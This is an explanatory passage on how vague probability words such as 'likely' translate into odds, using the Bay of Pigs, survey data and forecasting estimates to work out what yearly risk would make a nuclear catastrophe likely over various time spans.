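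People can read very different odds into words such as "likely". In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a 30 per cent chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. In an online survey in February 2024, 67 per cent of American adults called a nuclear war within ten years very or fairly likely. This is hard to reconcile with the public's median estimate of a 10 per cent chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, although the questions were different.

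If "likely" means a chance of more than 50 per cent, the claim needs at least the following yearly risk of a global catastrophe:

| Period | Yearly risk needed |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.7% |
| 80 years | 0.86% |
| 200 years | 0.35% |
| 500 years | 0.14% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% |

The tournament's estimates for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 are equivalent to about 0.11 per cent a year for the experts and 0.05 per cent for the superforecasters. For a catastrophe to be likely over 80 years, the real risk would have to be about eight times the experts' figure or 17 times the superforecasters'. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree gives a median estimate of 0.9 per cent a year for a mistaken US or Russian launch. That would be just enough if every such launch led to a global catastrophe, but the estimate is very uncertain.

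If the risk stayed constant at the experts' figure, a nuclear catastrophe would become more likely than not after about 630 years. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and changes over time. If faster weapons double it every 20 years, the total probability of a catastrophe passes 50 per cent in a little over 90 years. If better institutions halve it every 20 years, the total probability never reaches 3 per cent.
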